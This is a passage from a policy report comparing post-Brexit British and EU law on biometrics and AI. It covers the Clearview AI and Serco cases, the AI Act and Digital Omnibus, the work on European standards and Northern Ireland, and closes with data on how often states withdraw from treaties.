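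Ireland and Scotland show that the opt-out and Brexit determine little by themselves. Ireland has the same legal freedom that Britain would have had inside the EU, yet its government's 2023 draft bill covered searches of recorded images, not live scanning. Scotland left the EU on the same day as England, but its police have not used live facial recognition. Scotland has had a statutory code on police biometrics since 2022, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition*. Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026) reports that the Scottish government wants to settle whether the technology is lawful before police deploy it. The Scottish commissioner supports using it in future, so this difference may not last. For now, police practice in Scotland and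 England depends much more on decisions in Edinburgh and London than on Brexit.

Leaving the EU removed one possible restraint on British police. The EU's police data directive allows police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary, and in January 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that Bulgarian police could not routinely collect fingerprints and photographs from everyone accused of a deliberate crime. Such rulings no longer bind British judges. But because of Britain's opt-out, it is uncertain how far the court could have restricted British domestic policing even before Brexit.

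The EU has not used its control over police data to push Britain towards EU rules. When the Commission renewed its adequacy decision on police data in December 2025, British police were scanning millions of faces a year and Britain had no equivalent of Article 5, so the Commission evidently did not consider one essential. The decision mainly protects data that arrives from the EU, whereas most of the faces police scan are those of people on British streets. A later review could be stricter. Since the EU treats the Article 5 ban as a data protection rule, a critic could argue that it is part of the standard Britain has to match, especially if British forces put photographs from EU police on their watchlists.

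The European Convention on Human Rights has restrained British police more directly than EU law. Bridges won partly under the Convention, and the Met wrote its new rules on watchlists and locations in response to that judgment. The Convention also binds every EU member, and in *Glukhin v Russia* (2023) the Strasbourg court ruled against Russia for using facial recognition to find and arrest a peaceful protester. If Britain left the Convention before Parliament had passed a strong statute, its police would no longer face the main legal limit that courts have enforced on their use of facial recognition.

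## Company use of biometric data: the Clearview AI and Serco cases

Private companies that collect face and fingerprint data come under general data protection law, where the British and EU texts still match closely. Regulators in Britain and several EU countries examined Clearview AI, an American company whose software finds people online from a photograph. They looked at the same database under nearly identical rules, so differences in the outcome should come mostly from how judges read the law and how regulators enforce it.

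### How Clearview works

The fullest public account of Clearview's system is *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), a judgment of the Upper Tribunal, a specialist British appeal court. Clearview's programs copy photographs from public web pages and keep those that show a face. They also copy details such as the page's address and the name on a social media profile. The system makes a template of each face and stores similar templates close together so that it can search them quickly. By October 2022 the database held more than 20 billion images and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day.

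A detective can upload a picture of an unknown suspect to Clearview and receive up to 120 similar faces, with links to the pages they came from. A coloured circle shows how close each match is, but the detective has to decide whether it is the same person. British police using live facial recognition delete the faces of passers-by who don't match anyone on a watchlist, whereas Clearview keeps every face it collects, including those of people the police have never looked for.

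When the British regulator acted in 2022, Clearview sold only to police and national security bodies outside Britain and the EU, and to their contractors. It had clients in the United States, Panama, Brazil, Mexico and the Dominican Republic, among other countries. A few British clients ran 721 searches during a trial of its service between June 2019 and March 2020.

### Whether British law reaches Clearview

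In November 2021, after a joint investigation with its Australian counterpart, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) proposed to fine Clearview about £17 million. The following May, the ICO (2022) announced a final fine of £7,552,800 and ordered Clearview to stop collecting UK residents' data and to delete what it held.

Clearview has no office in Britain, so the regulator's power over it depends on two articles of the UK GDPR. Article 3 applies the law to a foreign company if its processing is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, as the EU's Article 3 does for people in the EU. Article 2 of the EU text excludes activities "outside the scope of Union law", such as national security. British ministers had to adapt that phrase, and their version excludes foreign companies' processing in the course of activities that fell outside EU law just before the transition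 period ended. The British exclusion is therefore tied to the scope of EU law at the end of 2020, but the Upper Tribunal found no material difference between the two texts for Clearview's case.

Clearview initially won its appeal. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator's decisions, accepted that Clearview's clients monitored people's behaviour and that Clearview's processing was related to that monitoring. But it held that policing by foreign governments is outside the scope of EU law and that Clearview's work for them was too, so the regulator had no jurisdiction. The tribunal never properly explained why an exclusion for governments should cover a private supplier, and this became the weak point of its decision.

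The Upper Tribunal overturned that decision on 6 October 2025. It adopted a reading proposed by Privacy International, a charity that had joined the case, under which the exclusion only marks the division of powers between the EU and its own member states. The judges compared the EU to a members' club, whose rules would not need to mention people who never joined. Foreign states are beyond the GDPR's reach anyway, because international law stops one state from regulating another's official acts.

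Clearview argued that it shared its clients' protection because its searches and their investigations were "two sides of the same coin", so regulating one would indirectly regulate the other. The judges replied that these were separate steps in an ordinary commercial transaction, in which the client uploads a picture, Clearview searches for it, and the client then decides what to do. International law can protect a state's agents, but Clearview insisted that it was not one. Claiming to be one would have undermined its argument that it was independent of its clients and had nothing to do with their monitoring.

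The Upper Tribunal also held that Clearview itself monitors behaviour, which the lower tribunal had denied. Clearview said its system only sorts faces and no employee looks at the results. The judges agreed with the regulator that a hotel camera left recording in a lobby monitors people even if nobody watches the tape. They pointed to the material Clearview had stored on one American man, which showed him smoking, drinking, performing music, carrying a handgun and appearing repeatedly with the same child, and included more than one police mugshot. Clearview had made all of this searchable before any client asked about him.

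This reading also avoids a gap in the law. If a British police force used Clearview, the rules on police data would bind the force but not the company, so an exemption for companies that serve the police would leave Clearview's part of the work under no data protection law. The Upper Tribunal did not decide whether that result would be absurd, but said that Clearview's approach could produce "surprising results". Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law* treats Clearview's argument as a warning about exemptions for law enforcement in laws aimed at private companies.

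Clearview obtained permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Its ruling is still awaited. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three questions before the court, relying on Privacy International's account of them:

- whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in Britain;
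- if it does not, whether its processing is still "related to" its clients' monitoring;
- if it is, whether the processing escapes the law because the clients are foreign states.

Clearview has to win on the first question and on one of the other two, which makes its position difficult. The Upper Tribunal's definition of monitoring is very broad, but the Court of Appeal could narrow it and still rule against the company. If Clearview loses, the case would go back to the First-tier Tribunal, which has yet to decide whether the company broke the law. More than four years after the fine, British judges have ruled only on whether the regulator could impose it.

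### The same company in the EU

Italy's regulator fined Clearview two months before Britain's did, and the Greek, French and Dutch regulators followed later. All four fines were larger than the British one.

| Regulator | Date | Fine | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | |
| Britain | May 2022 | £7.55 million (€9 million) | |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | |
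| France | October 2022 | €20 million | €5.2 million in 2023 for not showing that it had obeyed the order |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | up to €5.1 million if the breaches continued |

All four EU regulators ordered Clearview to stop its unlawful processing. Clearview responded to the Dutch decision by saying that it had no customers or place of business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable.

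The four regulators all accepted that the GDPR applied to Clearview, so from October 2023 to October 2025 British law, as the First-tier Tribunal read it, differed from the position of EU regulators on almost identical wording. The Upper Tribunal closed that gap. Privacy International had submitted the Greek, Austrian and Dutch decisions, but the judges refused to rely on them because new factual evidence does not belong in an appeal on points of law. They did use EU case law, treating the Court of Justice's judgments from before 2021 as binding and a later one as persuasive, and they found the European Data Protection Board's guidelines helpful. Because part of Clearview's conduct took place before the Brexit transition ended, they also interpreted the EU's own GDPR, without being able to ask the Court of Justice what it meant.

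The comparison is uneven, however, because it sets British judges against EU regulators. Clearview contested its fine in court only in Britain. No EU court has ruled on its argument about foreign police clients, and one might have accepted it, as the First-tier Tribunal did in 2023. The two-year gap may therefore have come from litigation more than from Brexit. If Britain had still been in the EU, its tribunal could have made the same mistake, although it could also have referred the question to the EU Court of Justice before deciding. If the Court of Appeal now rules for Clearview, Britain will exempt a kind of business that EU regulators consider illegal, without Parliament having amended the relevant law.

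### Fines that nobody collected

Four EU countries have imposed penalties on Clearview totaling €95.7 million, including the extra French one, and as far as is publicly known the company has paid none of it. The British fine is also unpaid because the appeal is ongoing. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce fines imposed by foreign governments, and no regulator is known to have been able to seize a Clearview office or bank account in Europe.

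Regulators and campaigners have looked for other ways to put pressure on Clearview. In 2024 the Dutch regulator said it was investigating whether the company's directors could be personally liable. In October 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, partly because individuals who travel to Europe are easier to reach than a company in the United States.

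The size of the fines gives little evidence that British enforcement became softer after Brexit. The British fine was less than half the Italian, Greek or French fine, and less than half what the regulator had first proposed, but Britain's response falls well within the range of responses by EU regulators. Austria's regulator found in 2023 that Clearview's processing was unlawful but imposed no fine. Hamburg's regulator, in 2021, only ordered the company to delete the numerical template of one man who had complained.

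Losing its seat on the European Data Protection Board also made little difference to the British regulator in the Clearview case. The EU's procedure for joint decisions applies only if a company has its main office in a member state. Clearview had none, so each national regulator acted separately, as the British regulator would have done if Britain had still been a member.

Clearview did change its behaviour in Illinois after a settlement there in May 2022. It blocked searches of photographs whose location data placed them in the state, stopped creating templates from new ones, and began excluding images from web addresses containing words such as "Chicago". People in Illinois could sue Clearview in American courts, whose judgments it could not ignore. That is a more likely reason for the difference between Illinois and the EU than the strictness of Illinois's biometric privacy law, since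 EU law is also strict.

Even that remedy was partial, since Clearview estimated in January 2022 that only 2% of its images carried location data. Without such data, Clearview cannot easily tell which of its billions of faces belong to people in Britain, so the British order is also hard to obey. This may help to explain Clearview's claim, reported by Burt (2026) in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, that a deletion order could end its business.

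### Scanning staff at work

An employer with premises in Britain is much easier to regulate. Serco Leisure runs leisure centres for community trusts, and in May 2017 it began scanning employees' faces and fingerprints to record when they arrived and left and to calculate their pay. The ICO's *Serco Leisure Operating Limited and relevant associated Trusts* (2024) reports that the scanning covered more than 2,000 employees at 38 sites. On 23 February 2024 the ICO ordered Serco Leisure, a sister company in Jersey and seven trusts to stop the scanning and delete the data within three months. Serco said it would comply, and the ICO imposed no fine.

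An employer that identifies staff by their faces or fingerprints needs both an ordinary legal ground, such as its legitimate interests, and one of the narrower justifications for using sensitive data, such as a duty under employment law. Serco had neither, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO's Serco enforcement for biometric data use*. The regulator considered the scanning disproportionate because cards or key fobs could do the same job, and Serco had not offered staff an alternative. Consent would have been a doubtful justification, since few employees feel free to refuse their employer.

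National Technology News' *ICO orders leisure firm to stop using facial recognition to monitor staff* reports that Serco replied that outside lawyers had approved the system and the regulator had known about it for years. If so, the regulator was slow to act. It published its guidance on biometric data on the same day as the order, which gives some support to Serco's complaint that the rules had been unclear. But Serco had started scanning a year before the GDPR applied, so some of the delay dates from Britain's time in the EU.

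In a very similar case the same month, Italy's regulator fined five companies a total of €103,000 for using facial recognition to record attendance at a waste disposal site. It took a stricter view than Britain's regulator, holding that employers could not use biometric data for this purpose at all because no Italian law specifically authorised it with suitable safeguards.

An employer might have serious problems with staff clocking in for absent colleagues, have tried cards without success, and let anyone who objects to biometric checks sign in on paper. Under the British regulator's approach, that employer could argue that the checks were lawful, though it might not win. In Italy, it would lose regardless of its evidence until parliament passed a law allowing such checks.

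Other EU regulators take different positions. Spain's regulator had been more tolerant but moved close to the Italian view in guidance of November 2023. France's has opposed biometric time clocks since 2012 but allows employers, under conditions, to use biometrics to control access to their premises. The GDPR allows this variety because Article 9 lets member states add their own conditions for biometric data. Britain could have taken its present position on staff scanning while still a member, so the difference from Italy is not evidence that Brexit caused divergence.

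Clearview and Serco also began the conduct at issue before Britain left the EU, and the British regulator judged them by standards it had helped develop with its EU counterparts. A better test would be a biometric product that first appeared after 2020 and that British and EU courts both had to judge, preferably one sold by a company with offices in both places.

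## AI rules and technical standards after Brexit

When the transition period ended, Britain and the EU shared the same starting texts for data protection and biometric data, but not for AI. The European Commission proposed its AI Act nearly four months later, in April 2021, so Britain had no European AI statute to keep or amend. Data protection, equality and product safety law, which both sides still largely had in common, already covered some uses of AI. But Britain inherited no AI-specific rules that would have kept it close to the EU, and the adequacy decision gave the EU little leverage over any that Britain wrote.

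### Risk tiers and five principles

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It sorts AI systems into four tiers. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), a notice from Denmark's national standards body, Danish Standards, gives examples of each. The Act bans some practices, such as certain forms of social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police. High-risk systems are allowed, but their makers must meet requirements on risk management, documentation and human control. This tier includes software that screens job applicants or assesses credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as toys and medical devices. Limited-risk systems have transparency duties, so a chatbot's users must know that they are talking to a machine. The fourth tier, which includes spell checkers and most other software, has no special duties.

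Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which companies can adapt to many tasks. Their makers must document them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses "systemic risk". The maker of such a model must also assess its dangers and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the Commission. All these rules apply to foreign companies that sell AI in the EU or whose systems produce output used there.

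Britain took a different approach in a March 2023 white paper, which asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI and none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026).

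Suppose a British company sells software that ranks job applicants. It can sell the software in the UK without permission and has no AI-specific duties there. An applicant who suspects discrimination can bring a claim under equality law or complain to the data protection regulator, but only after the software has been used. To sell it in France once the EU's rules for high-risk AI apply, the company will have to check its training data for bias, keep technical records and enter the system in an EU database. The employer will have to tell applicants that it uses the software.

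UK in a Changing Europe notes that the industry welcomed the British approach and that American technology firms announced £31 billion of investment in Britain after President Trump's second state visit. This is weak evidence that lighter rules attract investment, because the announcements accompanied the visit and OpenAI had already chosen London for its first office outside the United States in 2023, before either side's policy had taken full effect.

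### The missing British bill

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The planned bill would have made those companies' voluntary commitments to the government legally binding. *UK AI regulation*, a guide by the law firm RPC, reports that the bill was due in late 2024 but was delayed, apparently because ministers wanted to stay close to the more permissive American approach. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's legislative plans, included a bill on alignment with the EU but none on AI (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*).

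Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister later that year, has not revived it. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Narayan reasoned that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that copyright law already makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, called the copyright claim an overstatement. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law does not ban training frontier models. Narayan's reasoning also leaves out the larger problem, which is that most of the models people in Britain use come from companies abroad.

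The closest thing to an AI law is a late amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services such as energy and water. The government tabled the amendment on 19 October 2026. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it aims to find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with details to follow in secondary legislation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece hostile to the amendment, interprets it much more broadly. In that interpretation, a foreign developer whose model an energy company uses could count as a critical supplier, and ministers could inspect it, make it test its models and penalise it for refusing. Both descriptions may be right, because the amendment gives ministers powers and leaves the rules for later.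 MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. Six days later, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office was still promising to pass the bill and add another amendment.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a September report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called the existing law "patchy and confused". It asked for an AI regulator and a bill that would ban the most dangerous uses and regulate others according to risk, which would bring British law close in spirit to the EU's AI Act. The government's reply of 20 November stressed the role of existing regulators.

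Two days earlier, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. These include the lack of compulsory incident reporting, of any power to halt a model's release, and of a legal right for the AI Security Institute to examine models. The institute, a government body with more than 100 technical specialists, can test new models only with developers' permission. EU law already covers several of these gaps for models with systemic risk. Britain and the EU therefore differ most over the most powerful models, which are also the main concern of proposals for international agreements.

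On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that common international principles should come before national legislation. He hopes G20 members will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit in November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has set no timetable for a British bill. The passive divergence on AI will therefore continue for now.

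### When Brussels delays

The EU has meanwhile changed its Act before much of it took effect. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. Cooley (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the old and new dates:

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
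| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on output from generative systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |

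The postponement delays the divergence between British and EU law on recruitment software by 16 months but does not reduce it, because the rules that will eventually apply are unchanged. Neither Britain nor the EU now enforces AI-specific duties on this software, but that was also true before July.

A few parts of the Omnibus do meet that test. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI. Instead, governments and the Commission must support such training. The definition of a safety component is also narrower. The new bans make EU law stricter, but British ministers had announced their own ban on "nudification" tools in December 2025, so the EU and the UK are separately moving towards similar rules on this subject.

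The postponement also has a lasting effect, because a stand-alone high-risk system already on the EU market before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if its maker substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). A recruitment tool first sold in Lyon in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. The exemption may not last long for software that companies update constantly.

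Some companies hold back products because of regulation, but here too Britain and the EU differ less than their AI laws suggest. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain had no AI statute, so its 7% must have other causes, such as privacy law or commercial choice. The AI Act can explain at most part of the four-point difference between Britain and the EU.

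### What people mean by AI standards

Burnham's office promised that the AI Security Institute would publish "new international standards for discussion" before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The phrase is ambiguous, because "AI standards" can mean legal requirements, technical standards or methods of testing models.

Legal requirements bind companies, and public authorities can punish breaches. For example, Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to use training data that is relevant and sufficiently representative.

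Technical standards are documents in which experts set out an agreed way of doing something, such as measuring and recording bias in a dataset. National and international standards bodies publish them, and following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

Testing methods are procedures for finding out what a particular system does. A tester might send recruitment software pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, or check whether a frontier model can break into a simulated computer network. Government institutes can agree on such methods without any change in the law, as members of the international network of AI safety institutes have tried to do.

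Britain and the EU have moved apart on legal requirements for AI, but their technical standards have stayed much closer because Britain remained in a shared standards organisation after Brexit.

### How a harmonised standard is written

CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies. CENELEC deals with electrical engineering and CEN with most other subjects. The EU relies on both to fill in the details of its product laws, which usually state a goal without specifying how to meet it.

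For the AI Act, the Commission formally asked the two associations in May 2023 for standards on ten subjects. They gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in 2021, for which Danish Standards runs the secretariat. National standards bodies send experts, who draft the texts in working groups. Each draft goes out for public comment in every member country. The experts revise it, and the national bodies then vote, with larger countries' votes counting for more. Finally, the Commission checks whether the text covers the law's requirements and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

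Only that last step makes it a *harmonised standard*. Under Article 40 of the Act, a high-risk system that follows one has a *presumption of conformity*, so authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may ignore the standard and prove compliance in its own way, but it then risks a regulator finding its method inadequate. For some systems, such as biometric identification, the maker can also assess its own product if it has applied the harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, an outside body must assess it.

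The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025. According to Danish Standards, only the quality management standard had passed its final vote by July 2026, and it was still unpublished. Drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were out for comment. Those on bias and data quality were not due for public consultation until September, a month after the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. Companies would have had to prove compliance without an agreed way to do so, which Cooley gives as the main reason for the postponement.

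The Commission first proposed that the rules apply a few months after it declared the standards ready, but Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. If the committee is late again, the rules will apply without its standards unless the EU amends the Act a second time. The Omnibus also tries to lighten the burden by requiring the Commission to request single standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws, though writing these may take the committee more time.

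### Why British standards remain European

The British Standards Institution (BSI), Britain's national standards body, stayed in CEN and CENELEC after Brexit. Neither association is an EU agency, and both already had members from outside the EU, including Switzerland and Turkey. They changed their membership rules so that BSI could remain a member.

Membership requires BSI to publish every European standard as a British one, word for word, and to withdraw any British standard that conflicts with it. BSI must not develop a rival standard while work on a European one is under way. When the quality management standard for the AI Act is published in Europe, BSI will have to issue it in Britain as well, even though Britain has no AI Act. This is close to dynamic alignment, except that it happens inside a private organisation, with no role for Parliament or the Court of Justice.

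BSI also has a say in European standards, whereas Britain no longer has one in EU lawmaking. British experts sit on JTC 21 and help draft its texts, but a 2022 EU regulation appears to reserve the final vote on standards the Commission has requested for the national bodies of the EU and the wider European Economic Area. British influence is easier to see at ETSI, a third European standards organisation, which covers telecommunications and which companies can join directly. In 2025 ETSI turned a British government code on the cybersecurity of AI into a technical specification, which it has since made into a European standard.

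British ministers decide which standards, known as designated standards, give a presumption of conformity under British product law. They have mostly chosen the European ones. Britain has no AI statute under which they could designate an AI standard, so a British company does not break British law by ignoring the European text on bias.

### How much shared standards achieve

A harmonised standard is written to support a particular law. When JTC 21 was working on quality management, an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but the Commission did not think it sufficient. ISO/IEC 42001 mainly helps an organisation manage risks to its own aims, while the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights, so JTC 21 wrote a new standard. A British company that adopts the European standard takes on methods designed for legal duties it does not have,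 and many will see no reason to adopt it.

The UK and the EU can also come to interpret the same standard differently. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it. If it ruled on the AI standards, British judges would not have to follow. Shared standards spare a company from designing its product twice, but they do not make regulators accept each other's certificates. The failed UKCA mark burdened manufacturers even though it relied largely on the same technical standards as the EU's CE mark.

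These objections are largely correct about legal protection, but they do less to weaken the claim that technical rules can stay common after a political exit. Whatever happens to the statutes, British and European engineers will have the same definitions and the same way of measuring bias, and a later government could give the standards legal force without writing new ones. BSI's membership of the European standards bodies would also make it harder to diverge. A government that wanted a British method that conflicted with a European standard could not get it from BSI and would have to write the details into regulations itself.

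Access to the EU market explains why exporters follow European standards, but not why the domestic standard in Britain is also the European one. American manufacturers follow European standards for the electrical goods they ship to Europe, although no American body is a member of CENELEC, and they follow different American standards for the goods they sell at home. BSI's obligations as a CENELEC member better explain Britain's domestic standard. For AI, the distinction may have little practical effect while the standards remain voluntary in Britain.

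The standards JTC 21 is writing also contain little about the most powerful models. They deal with high-risk systems. Makers of general-purpose models can show that they meet their duties by following a code of practice that independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025. BSI has no obligation to adopt that code. American developers can sign it whether or not the US has an agreement with the EU, and several have.

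### Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland still follows EU product law, so the AI Act may apply there. The Windsor Framework, the 2023 agreement that revised Northern Ireland's terms, lists the EU laws that apply in the region and treats changes to that list in two ways.

A new EU act that amends or replaces a law on the list applies automatically. The exception is the "Stormont Brake", under which 30 members of the Northern Ireland Assembly, from at least two parties, can ask the British government to block a change that would significantly affect everyday life. An entirely new act within the Framework's scope applies only if Britain and the EU agree to it in the Joint Committee that oversees the withdrawal agreement. Under the *Northern Ireland Act 1998*, a British minister generally cannot agree until the Assembly has passed a motion in favour. If the two sides do not agree within a reasonable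 time, the EU may take remedial measures.

The AI Act contains both kinds of law in this division, replacement and new. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, a page that tracks the Act's progress, lists only Articles 103 to 107 and 109 as replacement law. Those articles amend older rules on tractors, motorcycles, ships' equipment, railways and cars. They require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules on AI in such products, so they change nothing on their own. The UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2024) classes the rest of the Act, including the bans and the high-risk duties, as new law that needs the Joint Committee's agreement.

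In the parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2025) referred to an EU proposal to apply the AI Act in Northern Ireland "to a limited extent". British and EU officials finished discussing the matter in May 2026 and were due to report to the Joint Committee, according to the UK Government's *Joint statement following the meeting of the Specialised Committee* (2026). Unless the committee adds the Act to the list of EU laws that apply in Northern Ireland, its main provisions do not apply there. A Belfast company that sells recruitment software across the border in Dundalk must still follow them for those sales, like any foreign seller.

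The Omnibus has opened another route by moving AI-enabled machinery out of most of the AI Act and instructing the Commission to put the relevant safety requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation. Machinery law is on the Windsor Framework's list. The UK Government (2026) confirmed to the Assembly in August that the amendment changes the Machinery Regulation as it applies in Northern Ireland, and an Assembly committee has held an inquiry into it. The EU's attempt to simplify its AI law will therefore bring some AI safety rules to Northern Ireland that would otherwise have needed the Joint Committee's consent. Once the Commission has written these rules, they will apply to a warehouse robot sold in Belfast but not to one sold only in Birmingham, unless British ministers decide to copy them.

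## How often states leave agreements and what follows

Northern Ireland kept some EU law because Britain and the EU negotiated the terms of Britain's departure. They did so under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, which lets a member leave two years after giving notice, or sooner if the two sides agree terms. The members can extend the deadline. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and needed three extensions. Article 50 is a *withdrawal clause*, the part of a treaty that sets out whether a party may leave, how, and with how much notice.

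Britain's exit was unusual, because few states have belonged to anything as demanding as the EU. Records of other exits go back more than a century and give a better idea of how often states leave agreements and what happens afterwards.

### The law of leaving

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for leaving a treaty. Under Article 54, a state may leave in whatever way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the other parties consent.

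Article 56 of the Vienna Convention presumes that no party may leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. A state that relies on either exception must give twelve months' notice. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* traces the vague wording of these exceptions to the drafters' failure to agree on which treaties states could leave. Sir Humphrey Waldock, a British lawyer, had proposed allowing withdrawal from alliances and trade treaties that lacked a clause, but not from peace or disarmament treaties. Lawyers still dispute which treaties imply a right to leave. It is unclear whether Article 56 binds states outside the convention, such as the United States, which signed it but never ratified it.

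Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change in circumstances that were an essential basis of its consent, but the test is hard to meet. Hungary relied on this article when it abandoned a treaty with Czechoslovakia on damming the Danube, citing the end of communism and advances in environmental knowledge. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997.

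Leaving releases a state only from future duties. Under Article 70, it remains responsible for obligations and breaches from before its exit took effect. It must also obey the treaty until its notice period ends, though it can cancel the notice before then. Helfer argues that these rules discourage states from leaving just so they can immediately do what the treaty forbids.

Legal rules have rarely kept a state in a treaty against its will. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 although the UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization (WHO), whose constitution also has none, around 1950. Political scientists writing for Good Authority know of no organisation that has refused to let a member go. But the law did affect how these states returned. They rejoined within a few years, accepted the organisation's description of their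 absence as a pause in participation, and often paid part of the fees they had missed. When North Korea tried to leave the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights in 1997, the UN Secretary-General held that it needed every other party's consent. Denmark refused, and in 2000 North Korea resumed submitting reports under the treaty.

### Why negotiators include a way out

Helfer compares a withdrawal clause to an insurance policy. A government that signs a treaty cannot know how burdensome it will be in ten years or how the other parties will behave, and a clause limits its losses if the treaty turns out badly. Such a clause should therefore lead more states to join and to accept stricter commitments when they do.

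Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a government thinks a ten-year treaty has an 80% chance of gaining it 10 units a year and a 20% chance of costing it 60 units a year. If it cannot leave, the expected result is

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 600 = −40,

so it stays out. If it can leave on a year's notice as soon as the treaty proves costly, it suffers only one bad year, and the expected result is

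0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = +68,

so it joins. Helfer adds that a state with a lawful way out has less reason to remain a member and cheat in secret.

A withdrawal clause also makes a treaty less valuable to the other parties, because a state may leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and partners who expect this will invest less in complying themselves. Helfer (2005) concludes in *Exiting Treaties* that negotiators need exit conditions strict enough to deter opportunists but not so strict that states refuse to join or break the rules openly.

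Helfer's theory is plausible but difficult to test, since negotiators choose exit terms to suit each treaty. In a sample of 142 treaties that Helfer cites, 60% had a withdrawal clause, including almost all the human rights agreements but fewer than half of the security ones. The theory could explain either a high or a low share among security agreements, because uncertainty and the danger from opportunists are both greatest there. The EU is an awkward case because its members gave common institutions more and more power for about fifty years before Article 50, its withdrawal clause, took effect in December 2009. But Britain held a referendum on leaving as early as 1975, which suggests that members did not expect the missing clause to trap a determined state.

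The most common withdrawal clauses require a state to give six or twelve months' notice but not its reasons. Some are stricter. A state that tries to leave the Geneva Conventions during a war remains bound until peace, and many investment treaties protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after a state leaves.

### Counting exits

Helfer's 2005 study used the records of the offices that register treaties, and its count includes many routine exits, such as automatic exits when a state replaces an old labour convention with a newer one. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, used the UN's public treaty register and found 1,430 withdrawals, but kept only the unilateral exits, in which one state leaves while the others remain bound. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, relied mostly on news reports to count withdrawals from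 formal organisations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings.

| Study | What it counts | Period | Exits | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helfer | All exits from multilateral treaties | 1945–2004 | 1,547 | 32,021 ratifications |
| Schmidt | Unilateral exits from multilateral treaties | 1945–2010 | 572 | 74,255 ratifications |
| von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | Withdrawals from formal organisations | 1914–2022 | 387 | three or four a year |

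Exits are rare by any of these counts, and neither Helfer nor von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found them becoming more common. Threats to leave are much more frequent, but about 90% do not lead to an exit. In 2018, for instance, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs for American mail, and cancelled the exit before the notice period ended. The counts exclude states that stop obeying a treaty without formally leaving.

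In Helfer's data, exits in ten of the twelve five-year periods from 1945 to 2004 came to between 0.5% and 1.3% of all ratifications up to that point. That is a yearly exit rate of roughly 0.1% to 0.3% for each member of each treaty.

### From a yearly rate to a ten-year risk

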